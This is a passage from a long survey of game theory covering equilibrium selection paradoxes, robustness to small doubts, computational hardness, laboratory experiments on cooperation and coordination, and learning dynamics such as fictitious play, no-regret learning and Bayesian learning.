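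The proof expresses a game as an average of games in which a given equilibrium is the only one. In the stag hunt, a player who chooses Stag alone gets 0. Suppose the row player instead gets 4 and the column player −4, and that a second game reverses these payoffs. In each game, one player prefers Stag whatever the other does, so the other prefers Stag too, and joint Stag is the only equilibrium. If a fair coin decides which game they play, the expected payoff from choosing Stag alone is 0, as in the original stag hunt. Stag must therefore be a solution of the original game, which rules out risk dominance. The same argument works for Hare if we change the payoff for choosing Hare against Stag from 5 to 7 for one player and to 3 for the other. This rules out payoff dominance.

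A supporter of risk dominance would have to recommend Stag in each of the first two games, and Hare to players who don't know which of the two they are in. This apparent incoherence arises because, in each separate game, one player has an obvious choice that the other can rely on, and the coin toss takes this certainty away from both. So equilibrium selection is still possible under both theorems if we accept that a small change in the situation can change what players have reason to expect of each other. But then we can no longer solve a game by solving simpler games related to it.

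### Criteria that contradict each other

Some of the criteria from earlier sections also contradict each other. Payoff dominance and risk dominance select different equilibria in the stag hunt. Forward induction conflicts with backward induction, as Harsanyi and Selten apply it, on whether player 1 should give up a certain 2 to play the battle of the sexes.

Another approach rejects the mixed equilibrium that Harsanyi and Selten select in the battle of the sexes. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) proves the conjecture that we can make an isolated equilibrium the only one, by adding strategies that are inferior replies to it, exactly when a topological number called its index is +1. The two equilibria in which the players match have index +1, but the mixed one has index −1, so it fails this test even though it is the only one that treats the players alike.

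The way we write down a game can also matter. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss an example in which player 1 can take a certain payoff of 1 or play matching pennies, winning 2 if the coins match and losing 2 otherwise. Suppose that after turning down the certain payoff, player 1 can also choose a lottery that gives 1 with probability α and otherwise plays heads. The lottery only mixes options that player 1 already has, but adding it means that backward induction requires player 2 to show heads with probability (4 − 3α)/(8 − 4α), which makes player 1 indifferent between tails and the lottery. This probability is 1/2 when α = 0, about 0.42 when α = 1/2 and close to 1/4 when α is close to 1.

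A theory that ignores redundant options must give the same answer for every α, but backward induction gives a different answer for each, so no theory that picks a single equilibrium can satisfy both requirements. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) includes versions of both among its axioms. It treats sensitivity to redundant options as a framing effect, in which presentation influences people's choices though it should not influence rational ones. Unlike this contradiction, the other conflicts in this group reflect different views of what rational players can expect from each other, and a theorist could settle them by adopting one of those views.

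### Doubts that nobody can observe

Carlsson and van Damme derived risk dominance by assuming that players observe payoffs with small errors. Other small doubts can lead to other equilibria. Weinstein and Yildiz show this in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, using a version of Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game. Two players decide whether to attack. If both attack, each gets 0.4. A player who attacks alone loses 0.6, and a player who doesn't attack gets 0. Both attacking is an equilibrium, and so is neither attacking. Attacking is worthwhile only if the other player will attack with probability above 0.6.

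Now suppose that with probability 1/2 conditions are bad and the payoff from attacking is 0.8 lower, so that nobody should attack. Only player 1 learns whether conditions are bad or normal. If they are normal, player 1's computer sends a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1/2 chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost.

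If player 2 receives nothing, bad conditions are twice as likely as a lost message, so player 2 doesn't attack. If player 1 sends a message and gets no reply, there is a 2/3 chance that player 2 never received it and won't attack, so player 1 doesn't attack either. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so nobody ever attacks. But suppose the alternative to normal conditions is good conditions, in which the payoff from attacking is 0.8 higher and attacking is always the better choice. Similar reasoning then leads everyone to attack.

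A player who has sent or received twenty messages knows that conditions are normal, knows that the other player knows, and so on for twenty levels. An observer who had measured the player's beliefs to that depth still could not tell which of the two stories was true, or whether the players had common knowledge of the payoffs. Nobody attacks in the first story, everybody attacks in the second, and either can happen under common knowledge.

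Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this is a general phenomenon. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated deletion of actions that are never best replies. For any rationalizable action and any number of levels of belief, they construct a situation where beliefs are almost the same up to that level, but that action is the only rationalizable one. A refinement's prediction is therefore robust to small errors about beliefs only if it holds for all rationalizable actions, in which case we didn't need the refinement. Their later paper, *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, extends the result to long games with an "unrefinable folk theorem", in which suitable small doubts can make any payoffs covered by the folk theorem the only rationalizable ones.

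How damaging this is depends on which doubts we take seriously. The theorem assumes that every action is, in some possible state of the world, the best choice whatever the others do. Penta (2013) objects that this amounts to dropping all common knowledge about payoffs, which is too demanding a test in many settings. Kajii and Morris (1997) reached a different result by requiring normal conditions to be very likely from the start, whereas in the e-mail game they have only an even chance. Under that requirement, small doubts can select the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which nobody attacks, but not the one in which both attack. So the case for risk dominance partly survives where players start from known probabilities. Weinstein and Yildiz are concerned with situations that have no such starting point, which they think are common.

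### Mistakes that depend on the situation

The evolutionary case for risk dominance also depends on how likely mistakes are in each state of the population, which is hard to observe. If mistakes are equally likely in every state, the population of 100 stag hunters settles at Hare, because leaving Hare takes about 75 simultaneous mistakes and leaving Stag takes only about 25. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, ask what happens if mistakes are more likely in some states than in others.

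Suppose a person makes a mistake with probability ε when the population is near Hare and εᵃ when it is near Stag. Leaving Hare takes 75 mistakes and leaving Stag takes 25, so the chance of leaving Hare is roughly proportional to ε⁷⁵ and the chance of leaving Stag to ε²⁵ᵃ. If a is above 3, the population leaves Stag less often than Hare and spends almost all its time at Stag as ε shrinks. With a = 4, for example, if one person in ten makes a mistake near Hare, only one in ten thousand does near Stag, and the ratio between the two rates grows as ε shrinks. Making mistakes at Stag less common by a fixed factor would not be enough, because 25 mistakes at Stag would still be more likely than 75 at Hare once ε was small enough.

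Bergin and Lipman prove that for any long-run outcome the population could have without mistakes, some pattern of small mistake rates leads to behaviour as close to it as we like. Such patterns can be plausible. If mistakes are experiments, people at joint Stag have little reason to experiment, since they already get the highest payoff in the game, while people at Hare might experiment in the hope of a higher payoff.

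Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, responded by modelling where mistakes come from. Players can make fewer mistakes by taking more care, but care takes effort. A mistake at Hare lowers a player's payoff by 3 and one at Stag by only 1, so players are more careful at Hare, and the model again selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result comes from assuming that players focus on how much they would lose by a mistake, rather than from the effort of taking care. Bergin and Lipman's theorem thus shifts the disagreement from which equilibrium is selected to how players make mistakes, which experiments could in principle settle. It doesn't show that every equilibrium is equally likely in practice.

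### Equilibria that are hard to find

Even if theorists agreed on a criterion for selecting an equilibrium, it might be impossible to apply. In a two-player game, finding an equilibrium is easy once we know which actions each player uses with positive probability. But if each player has 20 actions, each has about a million possible sets of actions, which makes about a trillion pairs of sets to check. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, but the proof that it exists provides no quick way to find it. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is equally hard with only two players. Most computer scientists believe that no method is fast for all large games, though nobody has proved it.

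Selection can be harder still. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which each player receives at least a specified payoff. Nobody has a fast general method for NP-hard problems, and selecting the equilibrium with the highest payoffs requires solving problems of this kind.

The folk theorem tells us how to build equilibria of a repeated game out of promises and threats, and Michael Littman and Peter Stone found a fast method for doing this with two players. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008), by Christian Borgs, Jennifer Chayes and colleagues, showed that finding any equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players is also PPAD-hard. The difficulty is that two players who punish a third must randomise independently of each other, and it is hard to work out how they can do the most harm.

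Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman replied in 2014 that the problem becomes easier if the players have limited computing power too. The punishers can use encryption to agree on a secret, even though everyone sees their moves, and then coordinate random actions that the punished player can't predict. Coordinated punishments are easy to compute, so under standard assumptions in cryptography there is a fast way to find strategies from which no player with realistic computing power can gain more than a little by deviating.

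These results describe the worst cases, and many large games have a structure that makes them easy to solve. The results also can't explain the disagreement over the stag hunt, whose equilibria are simple to find. But they are a serious problem for the idea that players reach the selected equilibrium by calculating it, since in some games neither the players nor the analyst could do so.

### Sets of equilibria, and facts outside the game

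One response is to accept a set of equilibria as the solution, as strategic stability does. Hillas and Kohlberg defend this on the grounds that once player 1 takes the certain payoff, nobody needs a precise belief about what player 2 would have done. But they acknowledge that a third player betting on what player 2 would do needs exactly the belief that the set leaves open.

In *Polyequilibrium*, Milchtaich proposes a solution that only specifies which strategies players don't use. For every excluded strategy, some remaining strategy must do at least as well against everything the other players might still do. If player 1 can either take a payoff of 2 or play matching pennies for a prize of 1, we can exclude playing without specifying which side of the coin player 2 would choose. *Tenable strategy blocks and settled equilibria* also uses sets of strategies, and treats them as conventions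 in a large population whose members tend to forget unused options.

Using sets as solutions removes the contradiction over redundant options but does not solve the problem of selection. In the stag hunt, Milchtaich's definition accepts both Stag alone and Hare alone as sets. Merely allowing several solutions does not avoid the theorem of Norde and colleagues either, because it already covers theories that do this.

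The other response is that the choice of equilibrium should depend on facts outside the payoff table, such as the players' history and culture. Hillas and Kohlberg describe an old way to think about equilibrium, in which game theorists advise each player and all give the same advice. They suggest that this advice might well depend on real-life features of the situation that models usually leave out. Douglas Bernheim argued in 1986 that a theory of rational play should ignore such features. He wrote that the fact that two players went to the same school is extraneous, because the only substantive information in a purely strategic situation is the game itself.

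Hillas and Kohlberg answer Bernheim with a stag hunt in which an onlooker gains by guessing which equilibrium the two hunters will play. The onlooker knows that both hunters are rational and choose independently, but not whether rational people usually play safe in such games. Seeing one hunter choose Hare would be evidence that they do, so the onlooker would then think the other hunter more likely to choose Hare too. The onlooker lacks a fact about how people play that cannot be deduced from the payoffs.

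## How well do equilibrium theories predict people?

Experiments can supply the fact that the onlooker lacks. Experimenters put people in games with known equilibria, pay them according to their results, and record what they do.

### Cooperation in repeated games

Experimenters can create a game with no known last round by having a computer continue it after each round with a fixed probability δ. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) used this method with 266 students at New York University. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new randomly drawn partner for each. Players who both defected earned 25 points each. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. Players who both cooperated earned 32, 40 or 48 each, depending on the session.

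The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all their games. The number in brackets is the critical belief, which is how likely a player must think the other is to use permanent retaliation, rather than constant defection, for cooperating to be worthwhile.

| | Cooperation pays 32 | Cooperation pays 40 | Cooperation pays 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.5** | 10% (never pays) | 19% (0.72) | 39% (0.38) |
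| **δ = 0.75** | 26% (0.81) | 61% (0.27) | 85% (0.16) |

In the top left cell, defection is the only equilibrium action, and students learned to defect. First-round cooperation fell from 29 per cent in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to under 6 per cent about a hundred rounds later. In the other five cells, both cooperation and defection are possible in equilibrium, and experience did not reliably favour either. Of the 15 sessions in those cells, seven ended with more cooperation than they began with and eight with less. A cooperative equilibrium therefore seems to be necessary for lasting cooperation, but it is not sufficient.

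Risk dominance predicts cooperation better. Where cooperation was risk-dominant, meaning a critical belief below one half, it rose from 47 to 71 per cent with experience, although it declined in three of the nine sessions. Where it was only an equilibrium, it fell from 31 to 22 per cent. The size of the critical belief is more informative than a yes-or-no test. For example, the cell with δ = 0.5 and a payoff of 48 clears the equilibrium threshold by a wider margin than the cell with δ = 0.75 and a payoff of 40, but it had much less cooperation, as its higher critical belief would suggest. The ordering isn't perfect, since the cell with the highest critical belief, 0.81, had slightly more cooperation than the one with 0.72.

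The pattern holds beyond one university. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data of 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects. By the fifteenth game, 63 per cent cooperated in the first round where cooperation was risk-dominant and 20 per cent where it was not. But cooperation was high only when the parameters were very favourable to it. In two treatments with δ = 0.875, cooperation was risk-dominant, yet by the seventh game 86 per cent cooperated in one and only about a third in the other, where the loss from being exploited was about ten times as large relative to the gain from cooperating.

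People also need practice before δ has much effect. For one set of payoffs, the pooled estimates imply that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in a person's first game, and from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s found only a weak effect, partly because they gave people little chance to learn. Subjects were also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their last one had begun by cooperating, so two groups with identical payoffs can come to cooperate at different rates.

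These results count against several theories. Markov perfection and Harsanyi and Selten's rule for subgames both predict constant defection at any δ, which is hard to reconcile with 85 per cent cooperation. The common assumption that players will reach the best available equilibrium fails in most of the other cells. Subgame perfection also describes individual plans poorly, because constant defection, permanent retaliation and tit-for-tat account for most of what people do, and tit-for-tat is usually not subgame-perfect.

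The theory correctly predicts that people cooperate more when a game ends at random than when they know which round is last. Dal Bó found this in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, which compared games of the same expected length. The equivalence between discounting and random endings has weaker support. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of inducing the same discount rate and found more defection when people expected the interaction to last longer, although the standard theory treats the cases alike.

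### Is the problem really the number of equilibria?

If people fail to cooperate only because they are unsure what others will do, those failures should disappear once they know. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) tested this by pairing people with a computer that used permanent retaliation and telling them its strategy. With the payoffs in this experiment, the single best policy against the computer was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it was below.

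In the three groups of subjects, only 1 to 3 per cent followed the best policy throughout. Allowing for errors in up to about one decision in twenty raises the figure only to between 3 and 8 per cent. Among university students in the main experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 10 per cent at δ = 0.1 to 76 per cent at δ = 0.7, so they understood that a higher δ made cooperation more worthwhile. Many subjects also made errors that no belief about the opponent could justify. Between 40 and 54 per cent cooperated at least once after they had defected, when the computer was certain to defect for the rest of the game. Others cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently guessing that the current round was the last, and this became more common with experience.

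Uncertainty about others still explains part of the variation between people. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found in *Coordination and Cooperation* that people who choose Stag in a stag hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Earlier researchers had little success finding personal characteristics that predict cooperation.

Despite the link between the two games, people seldom use one to enforce cooperation in the other, which the two-stage example in an earlier section supposed they would do. In *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues had subjects play both games in every round, either with the same partner or with a different partner for each game. Subjects who had the same partner in both games seldom refused to hunt stag after a defection. The threat of refusing was too weak to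 prevent defections, and carrying it out also damaged coordination. Playing both games with the same partner led to more low-payoff outcomes than playing them with different partners.

### Stag hunts and team effort

Selection criteria do not always predict what people do, even in the one-shot stag hunt, for which theorists designed them. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, collected data on 970 subjects from eight experiments. In games where Hare was risk-dominant, nobody was choosing Stag by the eighth round in some sessions, while everybody was choosing it in others.

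They then had 70 students play sixteen stag hunts at once on one screen, for 15 rounds. By the end, the share choosing Stag ranged from 9 to 97 per cent across the games. That share was generally higher when Stag was the better choice over a wider range of beliefs. Widening the range had a large effect in games where Stag was risk-dominant but little effect where Hare was. Risk dominance alone did not determine the outcome. In one game where Stag was risk-dominant, 40 per cent chose Stag, while in another where Hare was risk-dominant, 50 per cent did.

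Dal Bó and colleagues also gave other students just one of these games. Each player got 90 if both chose Stag and 60 if both chose Hare. If only one chose Stag, that player got 20 and the other got 65. Among students who played this game alongside fifteen other games, only 20 per cent chose Stag in the last round. Among those who played only this game, Stag became more common with experience and reached high levels. Making the single game more complicated by adding actions did not remove the difference. A game's payoffs are evidently not enough to predict play, even among similar students in the same laboratory.

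A criterion that describes people's behavior poorly may still give good advice on how to play against them. In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) estimated how likely coordination was to succeed in a wide range of games. They found that the best reply to how people played was close to the solution that Carlsson and van Damme's method of slightly uncertain payoffs selects.

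Group size strongly affects which equilibrium people move towards. In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people choose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own. Any common effort level is an equilibrium, but each person earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and 70 cents if everyone chooses 1. About a third of the 107 subjects started at 7, but by the tenth round 72 per cent chose 1. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

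The payoffs help explain the difference. Raising one's effort by a step costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents if everyone else works at least that hard, so it pays on average only if the chance of that is above 50 per cent. A player with one partner therefore needs to be just over 50 per cent sure of that partner, while a player with 14 others who decide independently needs to be about 95 per cent sure of each.

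In a related game published in 1991, payoffs depended on the group's median effort, which a single cautious player can't drag down. Every group's median stayed at its first-round level. An observer could therefore predict the rest of the session from the first round, but not from the payoffs alone.

### Do people reason backwards?

The centipede game is a longer version of the growing pot of money from the section on refinements. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested a version in 1992 in which two players took turns either taking the larger of two piles of money or passing, which doubled both piles. The piles started at 40 and 10 cents. Under backward induction, the first player should take the 40 cents at once. This happened in about 7 per cent of games with four moves and 1 per cent of games with six. Most games ended in the middle.

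McKelvey and Palfrey showed that passing can be sensible if a few people are altruists who always pass. They estimated the share at about 5 per cent, which is enough for selfish players to pass early on in the hope of a bigger pile. A small chance of meeting a "crazy" type supports cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. This explanation leaves open whether people fail to reason backwards or correctly allow for opponents who might fail to.

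Experiments with chess players, who are used to reasoning backwards, have produced conflicting results in the centipede game. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that 69 per cent of games between chess players ended at the first move, and that grandmasters always stopped there. Students also stopped far more often when they knew they were facing a chess player, which suggests that their choices depended heavily on beliefs about the opponent. But in 2011, Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that chess players stopped at the first move only about 4 per cent of the time, and that none of their grandmasters did.

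Levitt, List and Sadoff also gave their players a race in which two people take turns adding small numbers to a total and whoever reaches 100 wins. Trust does not matter in this race, and many of the chess players solved it by working backwards from 100. Success in the race did not predict stopping early in the centipede game, so passing in the centipede game is weak evidence that these players could not do backward induction. It is still unclear why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently.

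### Do people read intentions into surprises?

Forward induction predicted behavior well in a 1993 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, who auctioned the right to play their median game. Everybody could see the price, and someone who pays more for a place than a low-effort equilibrium is worth must expect a better one. Groups that bought their places reached the best equilibrium, which groups in the earlier experiment had not. Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta later pointed out that the auction also gives the places to the most optimistic people, so inference from the price can't explain the whole improvement.

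Signalling games gave a less favourable result. Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt (1992) first ran a game like the beer-quiche game, and most play moved towards the equilibrium that the intuitive criterion accepts. They then changed the payoffs so that the criterion still picked the same kind of equilibrium, but inexperienced senders would tend to behave differently early on. Receivers learned from those early rounds what each signal usually meant, and play moved towards the equilibrium that the criterion rejects. Receivers had formed their beliefs about an unusual signal by seeing it before, and refinements leave out that source of information.

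### Models without exact equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium in 1995. Players make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer, and everyone's expectations allow for everyone's mistakes. In the usual version, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions b, u(a) is the average payoff from a given how the others actually play, and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 choices are random, and as λ grows they approach best replies.

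In the stag hunt with payoffs 6, 5, 3 and 0, Stag earns 4p − 3 more than Hare if the other player chooses Stag with probability p. A symmetric quantal response equilibrium therefore satisfies p = 1/(1 + exp(3λ − 4λp)), where λ measures how precisely players respond to differences in payoff. When λ = 1, the only solution is p ≈ 0.06, so nearly everyone chooses Hare. When λ = 5, there are three solutions, including one where 99 per cent choose Stag. Noisy choices can therefore leave only one equilibrium, but the selection problem returns when players are precise enough.

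Level-k reasoning drops the assumption that players' expectations are correct. A level-0 player chooses without thinking, often at random. A level-1 player best-replies to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, people picked a number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to two thirds of the average won. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. The average guess in the first round was about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22, the guesses that one and two steps of reasoning produce if level-0 players average 50. In the stag hunt, level-k reasoning makes a single prediction because it assumes a starting point. If level 0 chooses at random, level 1 chooses Hare, which does better against a random choice, and all higher levels follow.

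Neither model, in its basic form, describes how people change with experience, but fitted learning models do. Dal Bó and Fréchette assumed each student believes that some share of partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, updates that belief after each game, and then chooses the better strategy with some noise. They estimated separately for each student how quickly old observations lose influence and how the noise declines. Simulations with the fitted model suggested that their results would hold over far longer sessions than they could run.

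Flexible models can fit almost any data after the fact, so a fair comparison tests them on choices that were not used to fit them. James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown did this in 2010 with data from many experiments on games played once. Their most accurate model combined level-k reasoning with noisy replies. In 2025, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Griffiths ran a much larger study, with over 90,000 human decisions in more than 2,400 computer-generated games. A neural network trained on these data predicted choices better than the leading behavioural theories. By modifying the network, they found that people's ability to choose well and to anticipate others depends heavily on how complicated the game is. A single precision or a fixed level of reasoning therefore can't describe the same person across games.

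That benchmark covers first choices in one-shot games, where players have no history to react to. Drew Fudenberg and Gustav Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) tested a much simpler model on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It assumes that people learn from experience only whether to cooperate in the first round of a game, and that their later choices depend only on the previous round. The model predicted cooperation in unseen data at least as well as machine-learning methods that are harder to interpret, and it doesn't assume that anyone plays an equilibrium.

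## Do players who learn from experience reach an equilibrium?

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model replaces equilibrium with learning. Many theorists had hoped instead to derive equilibrium from learning, as Nash did in his mass-action argument. Whether this works depends on what counts as reaching an equilibrium and on the learning rule, the procedure that turns past play and payoffs into the next choice.

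### Best replies to past frequencies

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is one of the oldest learning rules. Each player counts how often the other has used each action, assumes the next choice will follow those frequencies, and chooses a best reply. In matching pennies, both players' frequencies approach half heads and half tails, as in the mixed equilibrium. When two players have two actions each, the frequencies always approach those of some equilibrium of the stage game.

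But the frequencies can match an equilibrium while the players do badly. Suppose the two drivers who met on a narrow road in an earlier section now meet every day, and each gets 1 for passing safely and 0 for colliding. Driver 1 starts with a slight hunch that driver 2 keeps left, and driver 2 starts with a slight hunch that driver 1 keeps right. So driver 1 keeps left, driver 2 keeps right, and they collide. Each has now seen the other choose the side they didn't expect, so both switch and collide again. If a hunch counts for half an observation, this goes on forever. Each driver keeps left on half of all days, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they collide every day, whereas in that equilibrium they would pass safely half the time.

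With three actions, even the frequencies may never settle. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 with a version of rock, paper, scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both players get 0 for a tie. Under fictitious play, the players can cycle through the actions in ever longer runs, so the frequencies keep rising and falling. Nachbar (1996) points out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that the players never notice these cycles, although an outside analyst can easily see them.

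### Learning without regret

Either driver would have averaged 0.5 by always keeping left, but got 0. Game theorists call this difference regret. If a player chooses aₜ in round t and the others choose bₜ, the player's regret after T rounds is

max over a of (1/T) Σ u(a, bₜ) − (1/T) Σ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where a is any single action and u is the player's payoff. A no-regret rule ensures that this doesn't stay above zero in the long run, whatever the others do. One such rule chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(ηG), where G is the total that the action would have earned so far and η sets how strongly the player responds to it. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version has an expected regret of at most about 0.006 per round after 10,000 rounds.

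If every player uses a no-regret rule, the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player their own part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring the mediator and committing to a single action in advance. A correlated equilibrium also requires that no player gains by deviating after hearing their part. For example, in the battle of the sexes, letting a public coin toss decide whether both players choose A or both choose B is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player an average payoff of 2.

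Players can reach correlated equilibria by eliminating internal regret, which is what they would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they played the first. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, so a guarantee of reaching either of these broader types allows more outcomes than Nash equilibrium does.

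Coarse correlated equilibria can include actions that are always worse than another available action. Suppose two players of rock, paper, scissors get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0.1 each for a tie. Each action also has a sloppy version that does the same thing but reduces its user's payoff by 0.05. If both players cycle through sloppy rock, sloppy paper and sloppy scissors in step, they tie every round and get 0.05 each. Playing any one clean action throughout would earn an average of (0.1 − 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.03, so neither player has any regret. The exponential rule would drop the sloppy actions, because their totals fall further and further behind those of the clean versions, but the no-regret guarantee alone doesn't rule them out.

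In some games the guarantee is much more informative. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player's frequencies approach an equilibrium strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating in any round earns at least 1 less than defecting, so a player without regret must almost always defect, even against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation would earn 3 per round and steady defection earns about 1. This is because regret is calculated from what the other player actually did, without accounting for how they would have responded to different behaviour.

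### Learning in games with several stages

For games with several stages, theorists use the extensive-form correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a complete plan for each player from a probability distribution, but reveals each recommended action only when the player reaches that decision. A player who disobeys receives no further recommendations. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying at any point.

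Andrea Celli and colleagues gave the first learning rules that reach the set of these equilibria without using the other players' payoffs, in *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2020). Their rules eliminate "trigger regret", which is the amount a player would have gained by following the recommendations up to a particular one and then switching to the best alternative plan for the rest of the game. The result holds for any number of players, provided they never forget what they have seen or done.

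*Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) gives learning rules for which the distance from equilibrium after T rounds is at most T^(−3/4) times a factor that depends on the game. Playing 10,000 times as many rounds therefore reduces this bound by a factor of 1,000.

The incumbent's empty threat in the entry game survives even this kind of learning. While the firm stays out and the incumbent plans to fight, neither has any regret, so the learning rule doesn't move them away from this equilibrium.

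### Players who learn each other's strategies

A Bayesian player starts with a probability for each strategy the other players might use in the whole repeated game, updates these probabilities after every round, and always plays a best reply to them. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players learn to predict future play accurately if their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually chosen. This condition is met if each player gives the others' true strategies any positive probability, called a grain of truth. Play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, although players may remain wrong about what would happen off the equilibrium path.

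For example, suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.75, each player thinks the other will either retaliate permanently after a defection or defect constantly, and gives retaliation a probability of 0.3. Cooperating is worthwhile above 0.2, as we showed three sections ago, so both players cooperate, each learns that the other is a retaliator, and cooperation continues. If both instead give retaliation a probability of 0.1, they defect, and each becomes certain that the other is a constant defector. In both cases their beliefs contain a grain of truth, and they quickly learn to predict each other, but their initial beliefs determine which equilibrium they reach.

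Kalai and Lehrer's condition is hard to guarantee. Nachbar shows that no player can learn to predict every possible strategy, however broad the player's beliefs. Whatever method the player uses to predict whether the opponent will play left or right, the opponent could play left whenever the method gives left a probability of at most one half, and right otherwise. The method would then never give the action actually played a probability above one half. So players can learn to predict only some strategies, and the question is whether these include their own best replies.

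Suppose two players of repeated matching pennies each think the other might always play heads, always play tails, or toss a coin each round. Both can learn to predict any of these strategies, but the best reply is to adapt to what the other does, which is not one of the three. For example, player 1, who wants to match, might start with heads while player 2 starts with tails. Player 1 then switches to tails, expecting more tails, and player 2 stays with tails, expecting more heads. Having now seen both heads and tails, player 2 is certain that player 1 is tossing a coin. If neither changes again, player 2 loses every round from the second on and remains certain of this.

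Adding more complicated strategies to the players' beliefs makes their best replies more complicated too. Nachbar considers sets of strategies that treat players and actions alike and include simple variants of every strategy in them. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the battle of the sexes, no beliefs allow both players to learn to predict every strategy in such a set and also to find a best reply within it. This also holds in any game where neither player has a weakly dominant action, if the players are impatient enough. Nachbar generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). He claims only that caution and rationality don't guarantee that learning succeeds, not that it is likely to fail.

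*An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology* (Zambrano, 2004) shows that the same difficulty arises when players try to work out each other's choices before playing. Suppose each of two firms thinks that its rival's output doesn't depend on the rival's beliefs. But each firm adjusts its own output to its beliefs, so each follows a more complicated rule than its rival thinks possible.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar asks players to learn too much. Nachbar's argument uses an opponent who always does what is worst for the player. In the driving game, a player who always keeps left would face an opponent who always keeps right, and both would collide every time. A rational opponent would not do this once they could predict the player, so the player doesn't need to learn to predict such behavior. Norman requires players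 to predict only the play that results when both respond optimally, and proves that this is enough for them to approach an equilibrium.

In coordination games like this one, players can succeed even with simple beliefs. Norman shows that it is enough for each player to know a limit on how many past rounds the other remembers and to start with a uniform belief over the strategies within that limit. The argument fails if they know only that the other's memory is finite. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends this line of work to language models.

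Norman's reply doesn't help in matching pennies, where your opponent gains by doing what is worst for you. If you stick to one action, the opponent's best response gives you −1, less than the 0 you could get on average by tossing a coin. In the driving game, by contrast, the other driver's best response to a fixed side gives you 1. In games where sticking to any one action hurts every player as it does in matching pennies, optimal play itself is hard to learn if the players are impatient enough.

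### Matching pennies with unknown tastes

In 2001, Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a stronger negative result that doesn't depend on the players' initial beliefs. Their example is a game of matching pennies between A, who wants the coins to match, and B, who wants them to differ. The loser buys the winner a treat that depends on the coins:

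| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a coke |
| **A shows tails** | A buys B some chips | B buys A a milk shake |

Neither player knows how much the other likes or dislikes each result. They play every day, and we first assume they care only about the current day.

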